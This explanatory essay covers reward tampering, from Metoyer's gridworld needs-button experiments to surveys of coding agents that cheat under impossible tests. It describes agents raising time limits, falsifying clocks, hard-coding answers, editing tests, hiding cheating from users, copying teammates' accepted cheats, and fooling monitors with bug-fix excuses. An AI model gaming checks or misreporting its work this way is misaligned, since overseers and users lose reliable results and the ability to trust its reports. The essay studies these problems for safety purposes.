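In total, learners solved DoorKey in 71 of 80 runs without the button and 2 of 80 with it. Learners with needs and a button also did worse than learners with no needs. When Metoyer rewarded learners only for the task, 11 of 20 solved DoorKey with normalization on. None did with normalization off, so the comparison can't be made in that setting.

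The learners with a button behaved almost at random. Metoyer measured how varied their choices were on a scale where picking all seven actions equally often scores 1.946. In DoorKey, the typical learner with a button scored between 1.84 and 1.94, depending on the setting. These learners picked up the key in 73 to 92% of episodes but opened the door in only 14 to 17%. They pressed the button on 6 to 10% of steps when the needs grew slowly, which is less often than chance, and on 19 to 27% when the needs grew quickly. Metoyer concludes that the program fails to learn the task and that its rate of pressing adjusts to how fast the needs grow.

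### Solving the task would have paid more

Unlike the agents in most discussions of reward tampering, this one does not earn the most reward by tampering. An episode that ends in failure earns nothing for the task and at most 0.75 from the needs, however the learner spends its time.

Metoyer estimated how much a successful agent could earn by computing the shortest solution to each of 200 layouts per task and replaying it with one or two button presses added. The best of these plans for each layout earned at least 1.462 after discounting. A rough calculation for DoorKey gives a similar total, since pressing the button on the first step earns 0.75 and reaching the goal after a typical 17 further steps adds about 0.8. When Metoyer replayed the trained learners on the same layouts, they earned between 0.69 and 0.72 in total, nearly all of it from their needs.

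The best plan uses the button but gains little from it. In a smaller grid that Metoyer could solve exactly, with only the needs to grasp and open, pressing the button added 0.012 to the best total when the needs grew slowly and 0.048 when they grew faster. A perfect planner would press it once or twice and then do the task. The ceiling therefore removed the incentive to abandon the task, as its supporters hoped, but the learners still never learned the task.

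Metoyer offers an explanation but didn't test it. A learner that acts at random presses the button about 91 times in a 640-step episode. That keeps its needs low, so it already gets most of the reward available from them. After that, it mainly learns from its needs when to press, and the frequent small rewards may mask the reward for the goal, which a random learner seldom reaches. The training records are consistent with this explanation. Of the 80 DoorKey learners with a button, 79 reached the goal at least once, half of them within about 27,000 steps, but few showed any sign of having learned from it.

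The button also reduces the reward for the steps that lead to the goal. Without it, opening the door for the first time gives a reward of about 0.25 or more, because the need to open starts at 0.5 and grows. If the learner pressed the button seven steps earlier, that need is only 7/160, or 0.044, and opening the door gives about 0.002. This smaller reward would remove most of the guidance that made the needs useful. But that can't be the whole explanation, because a learner that only lost this guidance should do about as well as one without needs, and learners without needs solved 11 of 20 runs.

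All of these runs used one training method, PPO, with almost the same settings. PPO includes a small bonus for varied behaviour, which Metoyer considers the setting most worth changing because the failed learners' behaviour was close to as varied as possible. With a different bonus, they might succeed. Nobody has tested this yet, so the result shows that a capped reward can fail in this way, but not how often it would.

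### Charging for the button

Metoyer then made each press cost something, in DoorKey with slow-growing needs and normalization on.

| Cost per press | Runs solved | Steps spent pressing | Average success over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% | 4% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% | 15% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% | 60% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% | 82% |
| No button | 20 of 20 | – | 90% |

In the small grid, a perfect planner stops pressing once the penalty per press exceeds 0.0114, so the change from failure to success happened around or above the point where the button stops being worthwhile. The two thresholds may not coincide, because Metoyer tested nothing between 0.01 and 0.1 and the small grid leaves out the need to explore. The total penalty for random pressing suggests another reason for the change. At 0.01 per press, 91 presses add up to a penalty of 0.91, slightly more than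 the reward available from the needs. At 0.1 per press, the total is 9.1, which gives a learner that acts at random a very strong reason to stop.

The program that applies this small penalty has to detect every press. That was easy in the grid, where the button was one of seven listed actions. A designer who could detect all tampering that reliably could often just block it, and any tampering the program misses goes unpenalized.

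### Predictions that failed

Metoyer wrote down predictions before each main round of training and recorded digital fingerprints of the later prediction files, but no outside service confirmed the dates. Of the 23 hypotheses, 9 failed. The most welcome failure came with the penalty of 0.1, where Metoyer expected 17 of 20 learners to keep pressing the button and only 3 to solve the task. All 20 solved it, though 7 still pressed the button at least once an episode.

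Metoyer also wrongly predicted that at least a fifth of the learners that found the goal but later failed would have partly learned the task first. Only 7 of 77 had, which changed the explanation of the main result. The button had mostly prevented learning and had seldom replaced something the learners already knew.

Several of the other failures involve "farming", in which a learner without a button relieves the same need over and over, for example by dropping the key and picking it up again. Like the robot that learned to turn in circles, such a learner exploits its reward rule without tampering with it.

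With normalization on, no DoorKey learner farmed when needs grew by 1/160 a step, but 9 of 20 did at 1/40 and 18 of 20 at 1/30. Metoyer predicted that farming would also appear in KeyCorridor, but no learner there was still farming at the end of training. A formula meant to predict farming from the discount rate and reward size also failed. The idea that learners farm because they discover the key before the goal failed too, since starting them near the goal early in training made no difference.

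Farming was also bad for the learners that did it. Picking up the key relieved one need while the other two rose to their maximum, and the farming learners that Metoyer replayed averaged a total of −0.94. Like the failure with the button, farming was a learning mistake that a perfect planner wouldn't make.

### What the button changes

Metoyer classifies the button as tampering with the input to the reward function, a category from Everitt and colleagues. Pressing the button doesn't change the reference, because the function still compares the needs with zero.

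It is less obvious that the button falsifies a sensor. A need in Metoyer's grid is only a number in the program, with no hidden quantity behind it, whereas a room has a temperature whatever its thermometer shows. After a press, the need to open really is zero. If the agent is supposed to look after its needs, the button is an extremely effective way to change the world, as a furnace is for a room.

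The designer, however, wanted the needs to represent progress on a task, so a low need to open should have meant that the learner had opened a door. By that standard, the button changes the sensor, because it breaks the link between the reading and what it represents. Someone could detect this by counting opened doors and comparing the count with the needs.

The distinction would matter more if the needs also affected what the agent could do. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, trained simulated agents whose reward depends on a reading of their own energy. In one of their environments, an agent whose energy falls too low can't move until a partner feeds it, and the episode ends if its energy falls further. If a button changed only the reading, the agent's need would appear to be met while its energy kept falling, and it would soon be unable to move. A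 button that refilled its energy would have the same effect as food. In Metoyer's experiment, needs affect the learner's reward and choices but never what it is able to do, so the experiment can't distinguish between these two kinds of button.

In Keramati and Gutkin's examples, saccharin changes the animal's estimate but leaves its body hungry, while water delivered through a tube changes the body but not the estimate. Metoyer's button changes the state and the reading together because they are the same number. The total reward from the button therefore stays under the ceiling, while the total from saccharin doesn't.

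### If the target could move

Metoyer's needs all have a fixed target of zero, and Keramati and Gutkin leave an adjustable set-point to future work. If an agent could move its own target, the effect on the ceiling would depend on which target is used to score each reward. A single need with the deficit D = (h − h*)² is enough to show this.

Suppose the state is 0 and the target is 2, so the deficit is 4. The agent can move either one, at no cost.

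The simplest rule scores each moment against the target at that moment. Moving the state up to 2 reduces the deficit from 4 to 0 and gives a reward of 4. Moving the target down to 0 has the same effect. The ceiling still holds because the deficits cancel as before. But the agent has no reason to prefer real relief, and if moving the state takes any effort, it will move the target instead.

A designer might try to prevent this by scoring each step with the target that was in force when the step began. Lowering the target then earns no reward, because the state hasn't moved. But this scoring also removes the ceiling on total reward. Suppose an agent starts with its state and target both at 0, so it needs nothing. It moves the target to 2, with no penalty. On the next step it moves the state to 2 and earns a reward of 4 for closing the gap. It then moves the target back to 0, again with no penalty,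 and earns another 4 by moving the state back to 0. These four steps earn a total of 8 and return both numbers to 0, so the agent can repeat them forever.

The deficits no longer cancel because one target measures the end of a step and a different one measures the start of the next. Over any sequence of steps,

total reward = first deficit − last deficit + all the deficit added by moving the target,

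where moving the target closer to the state counts as a negative addition. The agent is in effect paid for every need it invents and then satisfies. Discounting makes the total finite but doesn't restore the ceiling. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the last, the cycle is worth about 19 to an agent that began with no deficit at all, and a swing twice as wide is worth four times as much.

Under present-goal evaluation, the agent scores the whole plan against its current target, including the steps after the target has moved. It gains nothing by lowering the target. It gains nothing from the cycle either, because following the target to 2 counts as a loss of 4 and coming back recovers that loss.

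| What the agent does | Each moment scored by its own target | Each step scored by the target at its start | Whole plan scored by today's target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the state from 0 to a target of 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Moves the target from 2 to a state of 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Moves the target away and back, following it each time | 0 | 8 | 0 |

The middle rule is the most worrying because it looks like a cautious version of the last. It blocks the obvious trick of lowering the target but allows a worse one than any possible under the naive rule. The last rule blocks both tricks, but an agent that can foresee a change of target may then resist a good change. None of the three rules blocks Metoyer's button, which moves the state straight to the target and collects the full 4 in every column.

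### A target that moves by itself

An agent's actions can also gradually shift its targets as a side effect. Keramati, Durand and colleagues (2017) propose in *Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder* that this happens in addiction. In their model, a dose of cocaine is rewarding because it quickly raises some internal quantity towards its set-point. Each dose also raises the set-point slightly, and abstinence slowly lowers it again.

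The model was built to explain experiments in which rats could give themselves cocaine. Rats with access for an hour a day took a low and steady amount, while rats with six hours a day took more and more. In the simulation, 23 hours without the drug were enough for the set-point to recover from one hour with it, but 18 hours weren't enough to recover from six. The turning point was at about three hours of access a day.

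This drift is the opposite of the reference route, because the target moves away from the state and the error returns. It resembles the first half of the cycle in the middle column, where a raised target creates a deficit that the next dose relieves. An animal that counted each relief but overlooked the deficit the dose would later cause could keep finding the drug rewarding while its overall condition got worse. The model caps the set-point, so the escalation eventually levels off.

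The theory predicts that when experimenters shrink the dose, a rat should briefly respond much faster, because it still expects the old dose and falls short of its target. Simpler set-point models don't predict this burst. Keramati and colleagues report new experiments in which rats responded this way. The burst is good evidence that the rats were steering towards some level and learning what each dose delivers. It is weaker evidence that the level had moved. Keramati and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has an objective measure of the deficit that is independent of how much drug the animal takes.

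## Coding agents given an impossible time limit

Metoyer's button could set a learner's needs to zero, but nothing in the grid could move their targets. A coding agent, which is a language model that can edit files and run commands on a computer, often has more freedom because the files it can edit may include the tests that check its work. If its program is too slow to pass, the agent can write faster code, falsify the clock or raise the time limit.

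In autumn 2025, students in Boaz Barak's graduate course on AI safety at Harvard gave four agents this choice. The course had set an experiment on how impossible tasks or conflicting objectives lead to lying and scheming (Harvard's course web page, *CS 2881R*, 2025). The students posted their results on the forum LessWrong on 7 November (LessWrong's list of posts from the course, *CS 2881r*, 2025).

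### Sorting 10,000 numbers in a tenth of a millisecond

The agents had to write a Python program that sorted lists of up to 10,000 numbers. Tests checked whether each list came back in order and how long the sorting took. The students set four time limits. Python's built-in sort was fast enough for the two longest. The third was 0.1 milliseconds, or 10 nanoseconds per number for a list of 10,000, which no Python program could meet by actually sorting the list. The fourth was even shorter.

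The students also varied the instructions. Some prompts threatened the agent with shutdown and replacement if it failed, some threatened to restrict its freedom, and some made no threat. Half of the prompts forbade changing the test files, the time limit or the way the program was evaluated. The four time limits, three threat levels and two sets of instructions made 24 conditions, and the students ran each model once in each.

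Agents cheated 34 times in the 48 runs with an impossible time limit and never in the 48 runs with a feasible one. The students asked the agents to reason in private notes, and in 24 of the 34 cases the agent acknowledged there that it was trying to pass dishonestly.

| Model | Cheating runs, out of 12 impossible ones | Runs in which it acknowledged cheating | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 12 | 7 | Mostly stored answers in advance; sometimes put off the sorting until the program's output was checked |
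| Claude Opus 4 | 10 | 8 | Raised the limit or stored answers in advance |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 9 | Raised the limit, falsified the clock, rigged the comparison of answers or stored answers in advance |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2 | 0 | Raised the limit |

The time limit is the reference, and the measured time is the reading. Raising the limit changes the reference, and falsifying the clock changes the sensor. Putting off the sorting until the clock isn't running also falsifies the reading, because the work still takes as long as before. Rigging the comparison falsifies a different reading, the one that shows whether the list is in order, so the program can meet the time limit without sorting anything.

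The test lists were predictable, so an agent could sort them beforehand and have its program look up the results. This fits neither kind of tampering, because the clock is accurate and the limit hasn't moved. The measured time really falls, since looking up an answer is quicker than sorting. But the students wanted a program that could sort any list quickly, and its time on a few known lists was a poor measure of that. The robot that learned to turn in circles exploited its reward rule in the same way. A second clock would show the same time, so the remedy is to test the program on lists the agent couldn't predict.

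### The claim to be repairing a mistake

Agents that didn't acknowledge cheating often said that they had found a bug. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, reasoned that the limit was extremely strict and that a more realistic value would let the program pass. In a later run, Claude Opus 4 suggested that someone had typed 0.01 milliseconds when they meant 1 or 10.

It is reasonable to suspect that the limit was a typing mistake, since it really was impossible to meet. A typing mistake is also one of the likelier explanations for the setting of 11,100 at Oldsmar. A human programmer who came across such a limit would probably want it changed too. But the operator at Oldsmar restored a setting that the plant had already been using, whereas the agent made up a new one that its own program could meet. The agent could instead have left the limit alone and reported that it looked wrong.

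It is hard to know whether the agents believed the explanation, since a model's written reasoning can leave out what caused its behaviour. The change in the file can also be the same whether the agent was sincerely repairing a fault or making an excuse. Jiang and Tang, in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, found that agents sacrificed safety rules when they couldn't complete a task within them, and that better reasoning made this worse because the models constructed justifications for breaking the rules.

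### A small experiment with leading prompts

With only one run per condition, the results are weak evidence that the prohibition reduced cheating. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each cheated in 10 of 12 impossible runs, and more often without the prohibition than with it. Each set of instructions covered six of those runs, so each model must have cheated in all six runs without the prohibition and four of the six with it. If the prohibition had no effect and a model's two honest runs fell at random, both would be among the six runs with the prohibition about 23% of the time.

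GPT-5 Mini cheated in every impossible run, with or without the prohibition. In its notes, it reasoned that storing answers didn't involve modifying the tests. The instruction had named the files, the time limit and the judging, and the agent's usual method changed none of them.

The prompts were also leading. They told the agent to consider all available options, be creative and strategic, and remember that it had full autonomy. In 8 of its 24 runs, Claude Opus 4 wrote that the scenario might be a test. The students therefore repeated the experiment with milder wording and added a third set of instructions that forbade every kind of cheating they had seen. Cheating fell from 34 of 96 runs to 24 of 144. Claude Opus 4 went from 10 cheating runs to 1 and GPT-5 Mini from 12 to 8, while Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at 10 and Llama 4 Maverick rose from 2 to 5. Three of the models cheated least under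 the third set of instructions, but GPT-5 Mini cheated more.

None of these figures is a good estimate of how often agents cheat in ordinary work. According to *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, an account by the course's head teaching assistant, groups of about four students did the weekly experiments, which were optional and ungraded. But the difference between 0 of 48 runs and 34 of 48 is much too large to be chance, and it shows that these agents cheated when honest work couldn't succeed. Whether they would work honestly whenever they could remains unknown, because the honest solution here was a single call to a built-in function, which was easier than any of the cheats.

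### Rates in larger tests

Researchers usually call all of this behaviour reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designer didn't intend. In June 2025, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* reported that OpenAI's model o3 cheated in METR's tests, in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks and roughly 30% on another. On one task it cheated every time. In a task about writing fast code, it returned an answer that the scoring program had already worked out and stopped that program from measuring the true running time.

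People who tried METR's tasks could earn money for high scores, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way. METR adds that people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting their clock late, and that a few did this.

For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in existing programming benchmarks to contradict the written description of the task. They told the agents to follow the description, so an agent could pass only by violating it, which leaves little doubt about what counts as cheating. In large software projects, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in which one expected answer was wrong and 54% of those in which two tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained problems with one wrong expected answer, it passed only 2.9%.

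When two tests contradicted each other, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mainly by editing the tests, which changes the reference. GPT-5 and o3 edited tests too, but they also rigged comparisons and wrote programs that changed their behaviour when they detected a test. Such a program is like the stored answers, because the test accurately measures what the program did.

Models also cheat on tasks that don't involve code. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models in eight settings, most of which involved no programming. In one, the model acts as a salesperson whose valid sales fall short of a quota. It can't lower the quota, but it can log a sale that shouldn't count. In another, a customer service agent can withhold the link to a rating form from angry customers, which makes its average rating too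 high even though each rating is genuine. Every model cheated at least occasionally in most of the settings. Grok 4 cheated most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collects results for newer models. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's software tasks more often than any other public model tested with the same setup, and METR didn't consider the results a robust measure of the model's abilities. The software company Cursor had an AI auditor examine 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at another benchmark, and the auditor judged that 63% of the successes came from finding a known solution.

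These percentages come from tasks that gave agents an opportunity to cheat, so they don't measure how much of all work is dishonest. Rogero also reports a study by the research group Transluce, which searched real coding sessions for agents that overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Nearly 2% of sessions contained a flagrant or highly consequential case. That figure is more useful to someone who uses a coding agent, and it isn't small if the agent runs for hundreds of sessions.

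Newer agents may also be less open about their cheating. METR noted in 2025 that o3 described its cheating plainly. But Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that cheating is now quite common when agents work for a long time on very difficult tasks, and that agents often don't mention it, even to a user who would obviously want to know.

### Harder tasks and stronger models

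Evidence on how difficulty affects cheating seems contradictory. o3 cheated more on METR's harder set of tasks, though METR notes that o3 could also see the whole scoring function in those tasks. Rogero cites a 2026 benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which models that were honest on standard tasks sometimes cheated on harder versions. But Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on impossible versions of easier tasks than of harder ones.

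Making a task harder probably gives an agent more reason to cheat, since honest work is less likely to succeed. It can also make cheating harder, because the agent has to understand more of the software to find a shortcut. In the tests by Zhong and colleagues, honest work couldn't pass at any level of difficulty, so only the second effect remained. The students' experiment isolated the first effect, because tightening the time limit made honest success impossible without making the limit harder to edit.

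Findings are also mixed on whether more capable models cheat more. In *Chasing the Public Score*, stronger coding agents exploited their evaluations more often, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Zhong and colleagues saw the same general pattern, except that newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. According to Rogero, Cursor found more cheating among stronger models, except in the GPT family. On the SpecBench benchmark, more capable models cheated less overall. A stronger model can find more ways to cheat but needs them less often, and companies train their models differently, so there is no reason to expect the same trend everywhere.

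### When a model's own grade sets its reward

Scores on these tests don't change the model, so an agent gains nothing from a high one. METR explains the cheating as a habit that models learned in training, where high scores were rewarded, and carried over to similar-looking tests.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues have some evidence for this. They compared four pairs of models, where developers had made the second model in each pair by training the first with reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. The second model cheated more in every pair, by 32% to 170%. The average increase was about 300% in coding settings and 43% in the others, which makes sense because much of the training used coding problems. However, some of the original models weren't capable enough to cheat in the more complicated settings, which would exaggerate the difference.

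In Africa and Ting's self-grading experiment, models learned during training to inflate the grades they gave their own answers. A grade is a reading of the answer's quality, so a model that inflates it removes the error by changing the sensor, without editing any files.

When the grade had no effect on reward, the models barely overrated their arithmetic or their judgements of film reviews, and sometimes underrated them. Nearly all of the inflation on those tasks came from the link to reward. The results for summaries are harder to interpret because the experiment measured quality by how much of the wording matched a reference summary. A good summary can use different words, so even a fair grade may look inflated.

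Africa and Ting warn that separating grades from rewards may not be enough for more capable models. Such a model might recognize that people use its grades to decide whether to deploy it, which would give it a reason to inflate them even if they never affect its training.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Coding agents increasingly work in teams and read each other's code. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on whether cheating spreads through shared code. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which a correct program would fail. The instructions forbade cheating to pass the test, but an agent could report the fault.

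When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 94% of the agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted then cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Agents working in a team might differ in other ways, so Vaid also controlled what appeared in the record. Adding one accepted cheat to the record raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% for a version of GPT-5.6. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

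An accepted cheat could influence an agent by showing it how to cheat or by suggesting that cheating is allowed. Vaid found signs of both. Agents copied a cheat much more often when it was labelled "accepted" than when the same code was labelled "rejected". A single sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted led 30 of 68 agents to cheat when they worked alone and had no example to copy. In effect, the sentence replaced the written rule with a lower standard.

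However, labelling a cheat as rejected doesn't always stop other agents from cheating. When an AI reviewer read the code, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Although the reviewer had judged the work correctly, the record still contained a working example for everyone to read. It might be safer to remove rejected work from the record than to label it.

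Vaid also tested networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. The share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the final share was only 12%. Warnings were much less effective once the record contained an accepted cheat, and 82% of agents then cheated despite a warning.

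It is unclear how long the influence of seeing an accepted cheat lasts. Agents that had seen one cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem.

A less controlled case involved 100 Google DeepMind agents that were proving theorems. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one agent found that it could make a theorem trivially true by changing the meaning of its symbols. A shared library automatically stored every accepted proof, and other agents found the false ones there. The swarm had solved 37 problems honestly, and tbreak reports that it then "solved" the remaining 34 in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents audited the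 false proofs, warned others or complained, but they had no way to stop the cheating.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a real incident in which one of OpenAI's agents was unlikely to find the message board where others shared exploits unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. Some of the cheating that seems to spread between agents may therefore come from agents that were already inclined to cheat. Vaid's experiments avoid this problem by controlling what each agent sees, but they cover only programming tasks with a faulty test.

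### Locked files, hidden tests and separate clocks

Making the tests and the time limit read-only prevents an agent from changing the reference. In the students' experiment, this would have blocked both of Llama 4 Maverick's cheats but probably none of GPT-5 Mini's. Zhong and colleagues found that read-only tests worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing them, but didn't stop agents from rigging comparisons or recognizing particular tests. The false proofs at DeepMind left the text of each theorem unchanged, so locking the text would not have stopped the agent, which could still redefine the symbols.

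Preventing the agent from changing the time limit doesn't help if it can falsify the clock. The direct remedy is to time the program and check its answers in a separate process that the agent can't alter, just as an industrial shutdown system has its own sensor. Extra clocks would help only if most of them were protected from the agent.

An agent can't pass hidden tests by storing the answers, because it has never seen the lists. Hiding all the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero in experiments by Zhong and colleagues, but the agents also did worse on ordinary tasks, where they use test results to find their mistakes. Showing agents some tests and hiding others would avoid this problem. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) used held-out tests to detect cheating and found that the tests added very little to an AI judge's verdict. This may be because a program can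 store the answers to known tests and still work correctly on everything else. For the sorting task, the hidden tests would have to time the program as well as check the order of its output.

### Telling agents not to cheat

Prohibiting cheating doesn't physically prevent it, and the results vary widely. METR ran o3 20 times with each of several prompts on one task. According to figures Rogero reproduces, o3 planned to cheat in 16 runs with the original prompt, 16 when told not to cheat, and 19 when told to use only methods the designer likely intended. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a one-week project, also found that clearer instructions didn't help, though an instruction that described the situation reduced cheating to 3 of 10 runs. In *Chasing the Public Score*, by contrast, an explicit prohibition cut exploitation from 100% to 8.3%.

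The wording of the prompt may explain part of this. On short problems with contradictory tests, Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-5 cheated more than 85% of the time when the prompt only forbade changing the tests. It cheated 1% of the time when the prompt also told it not to tailor its code to pass, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. The longer prompt ruled out more ways to cheat and gave the agent an acceptable alternative to passing.

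Letting an agent stop without finishing the task seems to matter by itself. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end a task by flagging it for a person, cheating on contradictory tests in large projects fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that permission to skip an impossible task helped OpenAI's and xAI's models but not the others. They add that their specific prohibitions probably worked better than prohibitions would in practice, because a designer seldom knows every possible cheat in advance.

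### Monitors

In principle, a monitor can catch any of these cheats, but only if it recognizes them as cheats. The students used GPT-5 Mini to look for cheating by Claude Opus 4 and by another copy of GPT-5 Mini. When the monitor saw only the code, it often accepted a raised time limit as a bug fix, though it spotted stored answers more easily. When it could also read the agent's notes, it caught most of the cheats but raised more false alarms. For example, it flagged a run in which the agent had considered storing answers but then used the ordinary sort.

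Zhong and colleagues had similar trouble. Their AI monitors caught 86 to 89% of cheats on short problems but only 42 to 65% in large software projects. One agent contradicted its task, and the monitor accepted its explanation that it was preserving "backward compatibility", meaning that older programs would still work. There might have been a legitimate reason to change the limit in the sorting task or to keep the old behaviour in this one, and the monitor couldn't determine that from the code.

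Developers could penalize cheating in training whenever a monitor detects it, but, as with the charge for Metoyer's button, the penalty misses undetected cheating. METR warns that this would reward subtler cheating and might teach models to leave cheating out of their written reasoning. It suggests using the monitor to find weaknesses in the scoring and fix them, without punishing the model. That is slower, and agents may look for other ways to cheat. Rogero reports that when developers of the Qwen models blocked some of the commands their agents were using to find answers online, the agents tried to get around the block with other commands.
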